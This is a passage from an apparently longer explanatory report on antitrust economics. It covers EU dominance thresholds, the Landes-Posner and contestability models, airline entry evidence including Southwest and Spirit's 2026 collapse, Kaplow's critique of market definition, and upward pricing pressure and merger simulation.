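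The Commission gives two examples of how a firm with a market share below 40 percent could still be dominant. Customers may generally depend on it, as the travel agents did on British Airways, or its competitors may lack the capacity to serve customers who want to leave. Mondaq compares the first example to French and German rules against abusing a trading partner's dependence. High shares are less informative in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, because they may not last, but a high share that stays stable can be reliable evidence even there.

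The Commission also treats dominance as something a firm either has or lacks in a market, whereas market power comes in degrees and firms that are not dominant can have some. Once the Commission has established dominance, Article 102 applies regardless of how much market power the firm has, though the degree of power may still help to show whether a particular practice could exclude rivals. The Commission's draft of August 2024 had referred to a "degree of dominance", which is hard to reconcile with a yes-or-no concept.

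That draft also omitted the earlier guidance's 40 percent line. It mentioned only, in a footnote citing a 1986 judgment, that a share below 10 percent excluded dominance except in exceptional circumstances. The Commission probably dropped the line because the document's purpose had changed. *The European Commission's Draft Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses* (Akman, Fumagalli and Motta, 2024) points out that the earlier guidance set enforcement priorities, while the draft was meant to codify the case law. The 40 percent line was based on the Commission's experience. No judgment had established it, and *British Airways* was slightly at odds with it.

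Business groups objected strongly. AmCham EU (2024), which represents American businesses in Europe, criticised the loss of the safe harbour, and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) called the idea of dominance below 10 percent "illogical". Akman and colleagues thought the draft gave the Commission too much discretion to find small firms dominant. In April 2025, *EU may revisit 'safe harbor' protection in new dominance-abuse guidelines* (Crofts, 2025) reported that Linsey McCallum, a senior Commission official, had promised to reconsider the matter. The final text restores the line and again attributes it to the Commission's experience. It also describes the guidelines as based on the Commission's own past decisions as well as the case law, which allows for a figure that no court had set.

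The American and European lines now compare roughly as follows.

| Firm's share | Monopoly power in the US | Dominance in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70 percent | Courts generally infer it if entry barriers are high | Evidence by itself if the share lasts |
| 50 to 70 percent | Uncertain; some courts accept 65 percent | Evidence by itself if the share lasts |
| 40 to 50 percent | Rare | Possible, depending on other factors |
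| Below 40 percent | Very unlikely | Generally unlikely, with exceptions |

### A bright line or a sliding scale

The best argument for a fixed line, as for the merger presumption, is that it makes the law more predictable for companies. Addleshaw Goddard's *Brand new guidelines* notes that many companies had used the 40 percent figure to quickly assess their legal risk. Without it, a cautious company might drop a discount that would benefit its customers. German law has a firmer line, also at 40 percent, but it works in the opposite direction, since a firm that reaches it is presumed dominant.

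As with mergers, a share threshold is less useful when the definition of the market is in dispute. Alcoa's share was below 40 percent by the trial judge's count and above 50 percent by either of the other two. In 1956 the chemical company du Pont avoided a finding of monopoly because the Supreme Court counted other wrapping materials in the same market as du Pont's cellophane.

Firms with the same share can also have very different amounts of power. In 1981 William Landes, an economist, and Richard Posner, a legal scholar, published a formula for a large firm whose many small rivals take its price as given. If the price rises by 1 percent, total demand falls by ε percent and the rivals expand their output by e percent. The large firm, with share s, loses sales for both reasons. As a percentage of its own sales, the loss is

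ε/s + e·(1 − s)/s

This is the elasticity of demand that the firm faces. Its Lerner index is therefore

L = s / (ε + (1 − s)·e)

In a market with a demand elasticity of 1.5, a firm with a 35 percent share whose rivals have no spare capacity (a supply elasticity, e, of zero) has a Lerner index of 0.23. A firm with a 60 percent share whose rivals would expand output by 5 percent for each 1 percent rise in price has an index of only 0.17. Judged by share alone, only the second firm would look dominant in Europe. The Commission's exception for rivals with limited capacity addresses the first firm's case.

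The formula also suggests that a low share is better evidence of weakness than a high share is of strength. Rivals do not normally cut their output when the price rises, so L can be no greater than s/ε. At an elasticity of 1.5, a firm with 10 percent of the market has an index of at most 0.07. A larger share raises this limit, but the firm's index may be far below it if rivals can expand easily. At 40 percent the limit is 0.27, which would allow a price 36 percent above marginal cost, so the Commission has good reason to allow exceptions to its safe harbour.

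A court could in principle estimate these elasticities instead of using a threshold, but they are hard to measure, and the court would still have to decide whether the law applies. The Commission compromises by using a yes-or-no test for dominance and considering the degree of power when it examines the firm's conduct. Mondaq expects this to make cases against "ultra-dominant" firms easier to prove. The compromise does not help customers of a firm that has considerable power but falls just short of dominance, because Article 102 does not apply to that firm.

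## The case for judging entry rather than share, and its test in airlines

A court that treats half of a market as evidence of dominance assumes that the other firms could not quickly replace the leader. Critics of share thresholds think courts should test that assumption before looking at share. A large firm has little power over price if its customers can turn to rivals with spare capacity, or to companies that would enter as soon as the price rose. Its share may also be large because of something that benefits buyers, such as low costs.

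### Large shares and low costs

In the 1950s and 1960s many economists found that concentrated industries were more profitable, and they usually took this as a sign of collusion or weak competition. According to Essential Scholars (2023), Harold Demsetz heard someone at a University of Chicago club claim that General Motors was the only car company making money. He reasoned that, if this was true, the high profits of a concentrated industry might instead come from the better performance of its largest firms.

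The six firms from the Cournot example illustrate his argument. Before any merger, the price is $100 and the HHI is 1,950. If the largest firm cuts its marginal cost from $80 to $72, its share grows from 30 to 40 percent, the HHI rises to about 2,410 and the average Lerner index rises from 0.13 to 0.16. But the price falls to $98.50. The merger of the firms with 20 and 10 percent raised the HHI only to about 2,220, and it raised the price by roughly as much as the cost saving lowers it. An analyst who saw only the HHI and the margins would worry more about the cost saving than about the merger.

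Demsetz (1973), in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, proposed a way to tell efficiency from collusion. If the leading firms in an industry collude, small firms can also sell at the inflated price, so they should be unusually profitable too. If the leaders are just more efficient, only the leaders should be unusually profitable. Demsetz used American tax data for 1963, which grouped firms by size, and found that large firms earned more in concentrated industries than elsewhere, while small firms did not.

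This evidence is weaker than it looks. Small firms in a concentrated industry may be too small to produce cheaply, so an inflated price might keep them in business without making them very profitable. A large firm may also owe its profits to something others cannot copy, such as a famous brand, and that advantage could give it market power even without collusion.

Peltzman (1977) considered a case in which the largest firms have both lower costs and high profits. A new technology may let a few firms expand, but the price may not fall enough to eliminate their extra profit, either because they collude or because the technology spreads slowly and leaves some older producers in business. He argued that in this case an antitrust agency that prevented the concentration would waste resources without helping buyers.

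Demsetz's argument weakens the case for a rule against large firms more than the case for the merger presumption, because a firm that wins customers by undercutting its rivals shows something about its costs, while buying a rival shows only that the firm could afford it.

### Rivals' ability to expand

Landes and Posner's formula shows how much depends on the other sellers. A large firm with share s has a Lerner index of

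L = s / (ε + (1 − s)·e)

where ε is the elasticity of market demand and e is the rivals' supply elasticity.

If a firm has 60 percent of a market with a demand elasticity of 1, and its rivals cannot expand at all, its Lerner index is 0.6 and it charges 2.5 times its marginal cost. If its rivals instead have a supply elasticity of 5, the index is 0.6/(1 + 0.4 × 5), or 0.2, and the firm charges 1.25 times its marginal cost. To reach an index of 0.5, a firm with rivals that responsive would need about 86 percent of the market, compared with 50 percent if its rivals could not expand.

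Kaplow (1982), in *The Accuracy of Traditional Market Power Analysis and a Direct Adjustment Alternative*, pointed out in response to Landes and Posner that courts usually considered substitutes, small rivals and entry, but did so intuitively. Intuition may not be precise enough. A judge who guessed a supply elasticity of 1 for the firm with 60 percent would put its index at 0.43, more than double the figure for an elasticity of 5. The right elasticity also depends on the period. Cement plants running at full capacity can hardly expand output within a month but may double it in five years.

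### Hit-and-run entry

The most ambitious form of the argument applies even to a firm with no rivals. In *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig described a market in which the threat of entry alone would hold a monopolist's price down to cost. They called such a market perfectly contestable. It has to meet three conditions:

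1. Newcomers can use the same technology as the incumbent and sell to the same customers on equal terms.
2. Newcomers can leave without losing money that they spent on getting in. They may have large costs, provided they can recover them, for instance by reselling their equipment.
3. Newcomers can start selling, and leave again if they need to, before the incumbent changes its price.

Suppose a single airline flies once a day between two towns. The flight costs $12,000 whether the plane is full or empty, plus $10 for each passenger, and 100 people travel. The airline breaks even at a fare of $130. If it charges $160, it makes $3,000 a day. A newcomer could lease a plane, charge $155, take all 100 passengers and make $2,500 a day. When the incumbent cut its fare in response, the newcomer would return the plane and keep its profit. Economists call this hit-and-run entry. The incumbent can prevent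 it only by charging $130 from the start, since anyone who undercut that fare would lose money.

At $130 this airline has the whole market and an HHI of 10,000, yet it only covers its costs. Its Lerner index is 0.92, because carrying one more passenger costs only $10. By both measures the airline would appear to have great market power, even though buyers could not pay less without a subsidy.

The theory's critics went straight for the third condition. Let π be the newcomer's daily profit at the old price, T the number of days before the incumbent responds, and K the cost of entry that the newcomer cannot recover, such as advertising and training. Hit-and-run entry pays only if

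π·T > K

If K is $50,000, the newcomer in the example needs more than 20 days before the incumbent matches its fare to profit from entering. If the incumbent can match the fare after one day, a K of just over $2,500 is enough to keep the newcomer out. Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds objected in 1983 that when an incumbent can respond almost immediately, even a tiny unrecoverable cost lets it charge the full monopoly price. A market that nearly meets the conditions may therefore behave very differently from one that meets them exactly.

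A newcomer could avoid the problem by signing contracts with customers before spending any money. An industrial buyer might agree to that, but airline passengers mostly book one trip at a time.

### Why airlines looked contestable

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which American airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of that year phased out these controls. Many routes had too little traffic for more than one or two airlines, and supporters of deregulation used contestability to explain why passengers on those routes would not be overcharged. Planes are an airline's most expensive asset, but they can fly to another city overnight, and there is an active market in used and leased ones. Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the Board in 1977 and 1978, called aircraft "marginal costs with wings".

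The theory also affected merger policy. In 1986 the Department of Transportation, which then had authority over airline mergers, let Northwest buy Republic and TWA buy Ozark over the Justice Department's objections. Each deal joined two airlines with hubs at the same airport, and the Transportation Department thought potential entry would restrain the merged firms.

If airline routes were perfectly contestable, fares would depend on distance, traffic and other influences on cost, but not on how many airlines flew the route. David Graham, Daniel Kaplan and David Sibley tested this prediction in 1983, using fares from the first years of deregulation. After controlling for distance and traffic, they found that fares were higher on more concentrated routes, so they rejected the idea that potential competition was enough to hold fares at cost.

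Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston reached a more moderate conclusion in 1987. They also rejected perfect contestability, but they counted potential competitors separately from the airlines already on each route and found that one more potential competitor lowered fares about a third as much as one more actual competitor. By then Baumol and Willig themselves had come to think that trucks and barges were better examples of contestability than passenger airlines.

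In 1989 Severin Borenstein found a reason entry was harder than it looked. Using fares from the third quarter of 1987, he showed that an airline could charge more if it had a large share of the passengers at the airports on a route, as well as on the route itself. A newcomer can lease a plane, but it may struggle to get gates, and it cannot easily win over travellers who are collecting frequent-flyer points with the dominant local airline. Borenstein also found that smaller airlines on the same routes gained little from the leader's high fares.

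Demsetz had seen a similar pattern in manufacturers' profits and attributed it to efficiency. At a hub, the pattern has at least two explanations. Passengers may be paying for a better service, with more flights to more places, or because loyalty schemes and scarce gates protect the airline from competition. The small firms' lack of profit is evidence against collusion, but it does not show whether the leading firm is efficient or protected.

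### Southwest's threats

The effect of a threat of entry is hard to measure because potential entrants are usually present all the time. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, avoided this problem by studying the growth of Southwest, a low-cost airline. When Southwest opened at a new airport, it started only some of the possible routes from there. Once it was at Washington Dulles as well as Cleveland, for example, it could easily begin flying between them. Operating at both ends of a route raised the chance that Southwest would enter it in a given quarter to 18.5 percent, about 70 times higher than if it operated at only one end. At that rate, it would enter more than half of such routes within a year.

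Goolsbee and Syverson followed 704 of these threatened routes between 1993 and 2004, and Southwest eventually entered 533 of them. The two researchers compared the large airlines' fares on each route with what those airlines had charged two to three years before Southwest reached the second airport. Fares had dropped 17 percent by the time Southwest arrived at that airport. On routes it still had not entered three or more quarters later, they were down 24 percent. The reduction eventually reached 29 percent after Southwest entered, so well over half of it came before Southwest began flying the route.

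Falling costs at particular airports do not seem to explain this. Fares still fell 15 percent when Southwest arrived, after Goolsbee and Syverson allowed for changes in fares on other routes from the same airports. Airlines also did not cut fares at neighbouring airports. For instance, a threat to a route from Chicago Midway had no visible effect on fares from O'Hare, the city's main airport.

These results show that a threat can lower prices, but they do not fit the theory of contestable markets very well. In a contestable market, fares would already have been at cost, and Southwest's arrival at a second airport would have changed little. Some of the fall may reflect Southwest's unusually low costs rather than excess profits, since the incumbents may have preferred selling seats at a poor fare to leaving them empty. Still, the threat came from one formidable airline that was likely to enter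 soon. Southwest also announced its move to Dulles six months in advance, which gave the incumbents plenty of warning, since an airline can change its fares in hours.

An airline might cut its fares before a rival enters a route either to discourage the rival from entering or to build customer loyalty first. On 223 routes, Southwest began service as soon as it opened at the second airport, so incumbents had little chance of deterring it. Fares on those routes showed no significant fall in advance, which suggests that deterrence was the motive for early cuts. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that the airlines had behaved the same way on both sets of routes.

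Lawford (2025), in *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, repeated the earlier study with data from 1999 to 2022 and found a much smaller response to the threat. Fares fell by 6 to 8 percent in the two quarters after Southwest reached the second airport, and this drop was not statistically significant once he allowed for errors on a single airline's route being correlated over time. After Southwest actually entered the route, fares were 16 to 18 percent lower. Incumbents added seats well before Southwest entered, which the earlier study had not clearly found.

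Lawford also noticed that fares in the 2008 study had been falling gradually for nearly two years before Southwest reached the second airport. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute the early cuts to announcements and industry gossip, which is plausible for the last few quarters but less convincing for the first ones, given a typical notice of six months. Southwest may have been moving towards routes where fares were falling anyway. But Lawford's own evidence is also limited, because his sample has only 78 threatened routes, and nearly 60 percent of them come from the openings at Denver and Atlanta.

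Lawford reviews several other studies of Southwest, including Daraban and Fournier (2008), Tan (2016), and Ethiraj and Zhou (2019). These studies use different starting points for their comparisons, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Years | Fare cut before entry | Fare cut after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson | 1993–2004 | 17 to 24 percent | 21 to 29 percent |
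| Daraban and Fournier | 1993–2006 | 4 to 6 percent | 15 to 20 percent |
| Tan | 1993–2009 | None | 10 to 16 percent |
| Ethiraj and Zhou | 2003–2012 | None | 11 to 18 percent |
| Lawford | 1999–2022 | 6 to 8 percent, not robust | 16 to 18 percent |

All five studies found large fare cuts once Southwest was flying the route, but their results differ on whether the threat of entry lowered fares much beforehand. Southwest is also an extreme case. Daraban and Fournier found that incumbents responded less than half as strongly to other low-cost airlines.

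For a more ordinary entrant, the best guide in Lawford's review is Gayle and Wu (2013), which included every airline and used data from 2007. Each extra airline on a route lowered the typical fare by 4.5 percent, while each extra airline that served both airports but not the route lowered it by 1 percent. The effect of such a potential entrant was about twice as large if it had a hub at one end of the route. High fares might attract both actual and potential rivals, which would hide some of the rivals' effect on fares, but correcting for this hardly changed the results.

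Mergers provide another test, because they can permanently remove a potential entrant. In a 2010 paper, John Kwoka and Evgenia Shumilkina studied the 1987 merger of USAir and Piedmont. Fares rose by 5 to 6 percent more on routes that one airline flew and the other was well placed to enter than on routes where the merger removed no potential entrant. The merger did not immediately change the number of airlines, their shares or the HHI on the routes that lost a potential entrant, so a presumption based on route concentration would have missed the harm.

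### JetBlue, Spirit and the missing seats

Entry was again at issue when JetBlue agreed to buy Spirit, a discount airline, for $3.8 billion. The Justice Department sued, and a federal judge blocked the deal in January 2024. Mint's *Why the collapse of Spirit Airlines means higher fares for everyone* describes the "Spirit effect" on fares as the core of the government's case. The airlines argued that other discounters would move into Spirit's markets, but the judge was not convinced that they would do so quickly or widely enough to replace Spirit.

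Spirit did not survive long on its own. It had lost more than $2.5 billion since the pandemic and filed for bankruptcy twice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spirit Airlines goes out of business after 34 years, ending operations immediately* (2026). In February 2026 it reached a deal with its creditors, but three days later war began in Iran and jet fuel prices soared, according to My Big Plunge's *Spirit Airlines is Shutting along with 17,000 jobs, 1.8 million seats* (2026). Spirit closed on 2 May, after the creditors failed to agree on a $500 million government bailout.

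Spirit's collapse doesn't show that the judge should have allowed the merger. The merger would have removed Spirit as a competitor two years earlier, and JetBlue, which has not made a full-year profit since 2019, would have faced the same fuel prices while also carrying Spirit's planes and debts. The lawyers cited in Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse* think Spirit failed because it tried to carry on as usual in its first bankruptcy when it could have used the law to restructure its operations.

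Other airlines quickly filled only part of the gap left by Spirit's closure. On 12 May Reuters' *Spirit Airlines' exit raises airfares* (2026) reported an estimate by Frontier, another discounter, that the industry had filled about half of the seats Spirit had earlier cut from its May schedule. JetBlue was expanding at Fort Lauderdale, formerly Spirit's stronghold. In June Hurt and Minshew's *After Spirit exit, other airlines flood into its former Atlanta routes* (2026) found that Atlanta still had fewer seats overall and only two ultra-low-cost airlines, while bankruptcy proceedings tied up Spirit's gates. Even if airlines can move planes easily, they can't move gates, and discounters that are losing money themselves can't add flights freely.

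The effect on fares is harder to establish. Spirit claimed that average fares had risen by 23 percent on routes it left between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but it had an interest in that figure, which does not account for fare changes on comparable routes. A simple comparison of fares before and after May 2026 cannot isolate the effect either. Isidore (2026), in *Airlines had the perfect conditions for jacking up fares. Then Spirit collapsed*, reported that domestic fares were already 24 percent higher than a year earlier, with jet fuel up 84 percent since January. In May Frontier expected Spirit's exit to raise its revenue per seat by 3 to 5 percent. By October it had reported a sharp rise in fares, which Cudahy (2026), in *Frontier reports airfare surge as jet fuel costs pinch consumers*, attributed to both fuel and Spirit's exit.

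Spirit had only 1.8 percent of the domestic market when it closed, a share that would have added about 3 points to a national HHI. If it held fares down across much of its network, its national share was a very poor measure of its importance. But a passenger in Detroit cannot use a cheap flight from Dallas, and Isidore notes that Spirit's share of seats was much larger in some cities, including Detroit and Las Vegas. Measuring shares by city or route would have better shown what travellers stood to lose.

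### How much discipline entry supplied

The American evidence suggests that an ordinary potential entrant holds down fares between a fifth and a third as much as an airline already on the route. A sole airline facing three potential entrants may therefore be under about as much pressure as it would be from one actual rival, or somewhat less. In the 1990s, more than half of Southwest's effect on fares may have come before it entered a route, but later studies suggest this was exceptional. None of the studies supports treating a sole airline as having no market power.

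Critics of market share therefore have a good argument for adjusting it but a weak one for ignoring it. Besides evidence that someone could enter, an agency making that adjustment needs to know which firms are likely to enter, how soon they could do it, and whether they have the gates and money to stay.

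## The case for measuring price effects directly

If an agency has to investigate rivals, entrants and costs before it can trust a market share, it might do better to skip the share and use that evidence to estimate the effect on price. By 2010 many economists accepted this for at least some mergers. Kaplow (2010), in *Why (Ever) Define Markets?*, went further and argued that courts and agencies should stop defining markets altogether.

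### Kaplow's circularity argument

Kaplow begins with Landes and Posner's formula for a large firm's Lerner index, which is valid only if every firm in the market sells the same product. The formula still accounts for substitutes from outside the market through the elasticity of demand, which is high when a product has many good substitutes.

Suppose a company makes 60 percent of the canoes in a country where all canoes are alike. The demand elasticity is 1.5 and the other canoe makers cannot expand, so the company's Lerner index is its share divided by the elasticity, 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. A judge then decides that kayaks and rowing boats belong in the market too, which cuts the company's share to 30 percent. The company's power has not changed, but the formula now gives 0.2. To get back to 0.4, the judge would have to lower the elasticity to 0.75, and the only general way to find that number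 is to multiply the old elasticity by the new share and divide by the old one. Using the wider market therefore requires the same information as using the narrow one, plus a correction that undoes the widening.

Judges do not make such corrections. They have a rough sense of how much power a share of 30 or 60 percent implies, and they look for the market in which that impression is least misleading. Kaplow sets out what this would involve if they did it carefully:

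1. Use all the evidence to form a best estimate of the firm's market power.
2. Work out how much power the firm's share would suggest in the narrow market, and how much in the broad one.
3. Compare each figure with the best estimate.
4. Choose the market whose figure is closer.
5. Infer the firm's power from its share of that market.

The fifth step replaces the best estimate with a worse one. In Kaplow's example, the law forbids mergers that would raise prices by 5 percent or more, and the best estimate for a particular merger is 10 percent. Market shares suggest an increase of 25 percent if the market is defined narrowly and 1 percent if it is defined broadly. The broad market's figure is closer to 10 percent, so the court adopts that market and allows a merger it should have blocked on the best estimate. The court could instead choose whichever market leads to the right decision, but it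 would have to know that decision first.

This argument holds even when the data are poor. The best estimate may be little more than a guess, but the choice of market rests on the same guess. Kaplow gives the same answer to people who defend market definition as a quick way to screen out weak cases. If two orange juice producers merge and it seems obvious that the market should include other juices, the judge must already believe that many buyers would switch to those juices, and that belief is enough to dismiss the case.

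Kaplow also thinks arguments over market boundaries lead lawyers to look at the wrong evidence. Lawyers ask how many customers would switch to one particular substitute, but a firm's power depends on how many it would lose in total. A firm that loses 10 percent of its sales to one close rival is no more constrained than a firm that loses 1 percent to each of ten remote ones, though only the first has an obvious rival to include in its market.

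### What markets may still be good for

Gregory Werden, an economist at the Justice Department, wrote the best-known reply. *Greg Werden in Defense of Defining Markets* (Wright, 2012) summarises it. Werden argued that defining a market has purposes other than turning a share into an estimate of power. It also separates the active forces of competition from those in the background, which helps an economist choose a model and a lawyer explain a case. American law requires market power to be durable, so a court must consider entry, and for that it needs some idea of which new products would be close enough substitutes to matter.

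Werden's technical objection is that Kaplow's formula confines all competition to one uniform product. If orange juice producers raise their price, grapefruit juice sellers may raise theirs too. The orange juice producers will then lose fewer customers than an elasticity measured at fixed grapefruit juice prices would imply. To allow for such reactions, an analyst has to decide which sellers' reactions to include, which is close to defining a market.

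Keith Hylton, a legal scholar whom Wright also discusses, thought that courts use market definition to weigh the harm that a wrong decision would do. A judge who fears that blocking a merger would discourage innovation may be inclined to define the market more widely. This describes judges well enough, but it is an odd defence of the practice, because a judge could state that fear in the opinion, where the losing side could answer it.

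Some courts may prefer market shares because they are reluctant to use other numbers. A judge who found that a firm could hold its price 20 percent above the competitive level would have to decide whether 20 percent is enough for monopoly power, and Kaplow observes that courts have resisted setting such thresholds. A share threshold lets courts decide in one step how much power a firm has and how much is too much, without explaining either judgment.

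In *Market Definition Alchemy*, Kaplow later maintained that none of his critics had refuted his argument. His logic seems sound if the aim is to find the market that best reflects a firm's power. But an agency could choose markets by a fixed convention, such as the hypothetical monopolist test, and then check whether shares computed that way have predicted price rises. Similarly, a motor insurer can set premiums by age and postcode without first estimating how well each customer drives. The hypothetical monopolist test needs evidence about demand, so it may save little work, and Kaplow thinks it answers a different question from how much power a given firm has. Whether the resulting shares are useful is still an empirical question that his argument cannot settle in advance.

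Werden conceded that less emphasis on markets and shares would improve many cases, and that courts did not need to define a market when a completed merger had visibly raised prices. But he predicted that abandoning market definition entirely would "bring chaos to antitrust litigation".

### Direct evidence in American courts

American courts have accepted direct evidence of harm for decades. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers had begun asking for patients' X-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate. A group of Indiana dentists formed a federation, called it a union in the hope of escaping antitrust law, and forbade members to send the X-rays. The federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson and about two thirds of the dentists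 around Lafayette.

An appeals court threw out the FTC's order against the federation, partly because the FTC had not defined a market or shown that the dentists had power in it. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Insurers elsewhere got X-rays without much trouble, while those in Anderson and Lafayette had to check claims in more expensive ways. The Court held that proof of such effects could make an inquiry into market power unnecessary, because market power is only a "surrogate for detrimental effects". The FTC did not have to show that dental bills had risen, since the dentists had withheld a service their customers wanted.

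The case is less radical than that phrase suggests. The dentists had openly agreed not to compete, and the Court had a rough market in mind, though nobody had drawn its boundary precisely. The Court knew that patients seldom travel far for treatment and that the federation was strong in the places where insurers had trouble. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Chicago applied the same reasoning to Toys "R" Us, which had pressed toy makers to withhold products from discount warehouses. The retailer had only about 20 percent of national toy sales, but the court accepted evidence of its agreements' effects.

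Direct evidence has played a smaller part in monopolisation cases. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that a firm clearly has monopoly power if it has profitably raised its price well above the competitive level, but that such proof is rarely available, so courts usually rely on market shares and entry barriers. Microsoft had more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. It argued that the court should require direct proof, and that Windows cost much less than a monopolist would charge to maximise its short-term profit. The court refused to require such proof and found the low price inconclusive, because a monopolist may keep its price down to increase later profits. It also noted that Microsoft had priced Windows without considering its rivals' prices, which a firm facing real competition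 could hardly do.

The Supreme Court limited the use of direct evidence in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), which concerned rules that stopped shops from steering customers towards other cards. The challengers relied partly on evidence that American Express had raised its fees to shops. The Court said they still had to define a market because the rules were vertical restraints, meaning agreements between firms at different stages of supply. It reasoned that such agreements often pose no danger unless the firm imposing them has market power, which cannot be assessed without defining a market. The first point is more persuasive than the second. A supplier's price may rise because a restraint has improved its service, so a court does need more evidence than a price rise, but it cannot use a market share to determine whether that is why the price rose.

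A merger's effect on prices usually lies in the future, but the companies' existing prices may be a good guide to it. When the office supply chain Staples tried to buy Office Depot in 1997, it charged about 13 percent more in cities where it was the only superstore than in cities where it faced both of its superstore rivals. Together the two companies had only about 5.5 percent of all office supply sales. The judge blocked the merger after defining a market limited to superstores, and Kaplow points out that the judge announced this market only after assessing the price evidence. In their 2010 merger guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC endorsed this kind of reasoning, saying that if prices for a group of products rise significantly when the number of rivals falls, that can itself establish that the group is a market.

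Even with such evidence, a court may decide a case by where it draws the market's boundaries. Farrell and Shapiro (2008), in *Antitrust Evaluation of Horizontal Mergers*, cite the 2007 merger of the organic grocers Whole Foods and Wild Oats. Whole Foods' own forecasts suggested that it would gain most of the customers of any nearby Wild Oats that closed, and its chief executive told the board that the purchase would avoid "nasty price wars". But customers could also buy groceries at ordinary supermarkets, so the trial judge put all supermarkets in the market and refused to stop the deal. The judge could treat the two chains as nearly a monopoly or as two small supermarket chains, and neither description was accurate because their shops differed substantially, though not completely, from other supermarkets. An appeals court later sent the case back.

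### Upward pricing pressure

Farrell and Shapiro instead propose estimating how a merger would change the firms' incentive to raise prices. The key quantity is the diversion ratio, the fraction of one product's lost sales that goes to a particular rival product after a price rise.

Say that firm 1 and firm 2 each sell one product, with prices P₁ and P₂, marginal costs C₁ and C₂, and sales Q₁ and Q₂. After they merge, their joint profit is

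(P₁ − C₁)·Q₁ + (P₂ − C₂)·Q₂

If the merged firm raises P₁ slightly and leaves P₂ alone, its profit changes at the rate

Q₁ + (P₁ − C₁)·(dQ₁/dP₁) + (P₂ − C₂)·(dQ₂/dP₁)

The first two terms are the same ones that firm 1 considered before the merger, and at its most profitable price they added up to zero. The third is new. It is the profit on customers who leave product 1 and buy product 2, whom firm 1 used to count as lost. With D for the diversion ratio from product 1 to product 2, dQ₂/dP₁ equals −D·(dQ₁/dP₁), so the whole expression becomes

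Q₁ + [P₁ − C₁ − D·(P₂ − C₂)]·(dQ₁/dP₁)

The merged firm therefore prices product 1 as if its marginal cost had gone up by D·(P₂ − C₂). Each extra sale of product 1 now costs it some profit on product 2. A merger may also reduce the real marginal cost, say by a fraction E. Upward pricing pressure (UPP) is the difference between the two:

UPP₁ = D·(P₂ − C₂) − E·C₁

Suppose two brands of running shoe both sell for $100 a pair and cost $60 to make, and a quarter of the customers who give up the first brand buy the second. The first term is 0.25 × $40, or $10. If a merger of the two brands cuts costs by 5 percent, it saves $3 a pair, which leaves an upward pressure of $7. The merger would have to cut costs by a sixth, or $10 a pair, to eliminate the pressure.

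Farrell and Shapiro proposed that a positive result should create a presumption of harm, which the companies could then rebut. Like the HHI presumption, it is a simple first test that an agency can make stricter or more lenient, in this case by changing how large a cost saving it assumes. The HHI suits Cournot's model, in which firms choose output, while UPP comes from a version of Joseph Bertrand's model in which firms choose prices for products that differ. In the published version, Farrell and Shapiro (2010) describe UPP as a better-grounded and more transparent screen than concentration for this kind of merger.

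The formula contains no market share, but it does need a diversion ratio, which agencies may estimate from customer surveys, records of lost bids or data on switching. Without such data, they may assume that customers who leave a brand switch to the others in proportion to sales, and the market boundary then matters as much as it did before. If each shoe brand has 20 percent of the market and nobody stops buying shoes, the diversion ratio is 20/80, or 25 percent. If a wider market gives each brand 10 percent, the ratio is 10/90, or about 11 percent, and the pressure after the cost saving falls from $7 to about $1.40.

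UPP also requires the margin on each extra sale. Farrell and Shapiro argue that companies have to know this figure to set prices, and that agencies can demand the records. Their argument is more plausible for an investigator with legal powers than for a researcher measuring markups across a whole economy from published accounts. The formula leaves out entry, new products and collusion with other firms, so an agency must consider those separately.

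### The gross index in American and British practice

Agencies often leave out the cost saving at first, because it is hard to verify, and divide by the price of the first product. The result is the gross upward pricing pressure index (GUPPI):

GUPPI₁ = D·(P₂ − C₂) / P₁

For the shoes it is 10 percent. A gross index is positive whenever some customers switch between the two products and the second product earns a margin, so agencies need a threshold above zero.

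The 2010 American guidelines described the same quantity as the value of diverted sales relative to the revenue the first product loses. The agencies wrote that they relied on this value much more than on the level of the HHI for mergers between makers of differentiated products. They also wrote that a harmful price rise was unlikely if the value was small. Shapiro, then the Justice Department's chief antitrust economist, said later that year that the department treated 5 percent or less as small.

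Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has found the index especially useful for retail mergers, in which two chains may compete in hundreds of places. When the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Asda planned to merge, the authority calculated an index for each of their stores in areas where both operated. It used a threshold of 2.75 percent for supermarkets, which included an allowance for cost savings. More than 500 local areas failed this test, and the authority blocked the deal in 2019. Some of those areas might have passed under the 5 percent rule that Shapiro had described, so agencies that compute the same index can still disagree about how much risk of harm to accept.

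### How merger simulation works

UPP measures the upward pressure on a price, and $7 of pressure does not necessarily raise the price by $7. Economists predict the new price with merger simulation, which has four steps, each with its own assumptions.

1. Estimate how the sales of every product respond to its own price and to the prices of the others. With 20 products there are 400 such responses, far more than most data can reveal, so the economist assumes a simple pattern of substitution. The data must also contain price changes that did not result from changes in demand, such as those caused by a rise in the cost of rubber.
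2. Work out the marginal costs from the prices. If each shoe brand sells 40,000 pairs, and a $1 price rise would lose it 1,000 of them, a firm that maximises its profit must be earning 40,000/1,000, or $40, on each pair. Its cost is then $60. This assumes that each firm sets its own price while taking the others' prices as given.
3. Put the merging products under one owner and subtract any expected cost savings. The economist usually assumes that the merger does not change the products, that nobody enters, and that the remaining firms compete in the same way as before.
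4. Find the set of prices at which no firm could gain by changing its own. This assumes that the estimated demand curves are still accurate at prices that may be higher than any in the data.

The second assumption can matter a great deal. If the two shoe companies were already colluding, they would raise prices together, and each would recover a quarter of the other's lost customers. Each brand would then lose only 750 pairs in sales after a $1 rise, so the margin would have to be 40,000/750, or $53.33, and the cost $46.67. A merger would not change prices, because the companies would already be charging what a single owner would charge.

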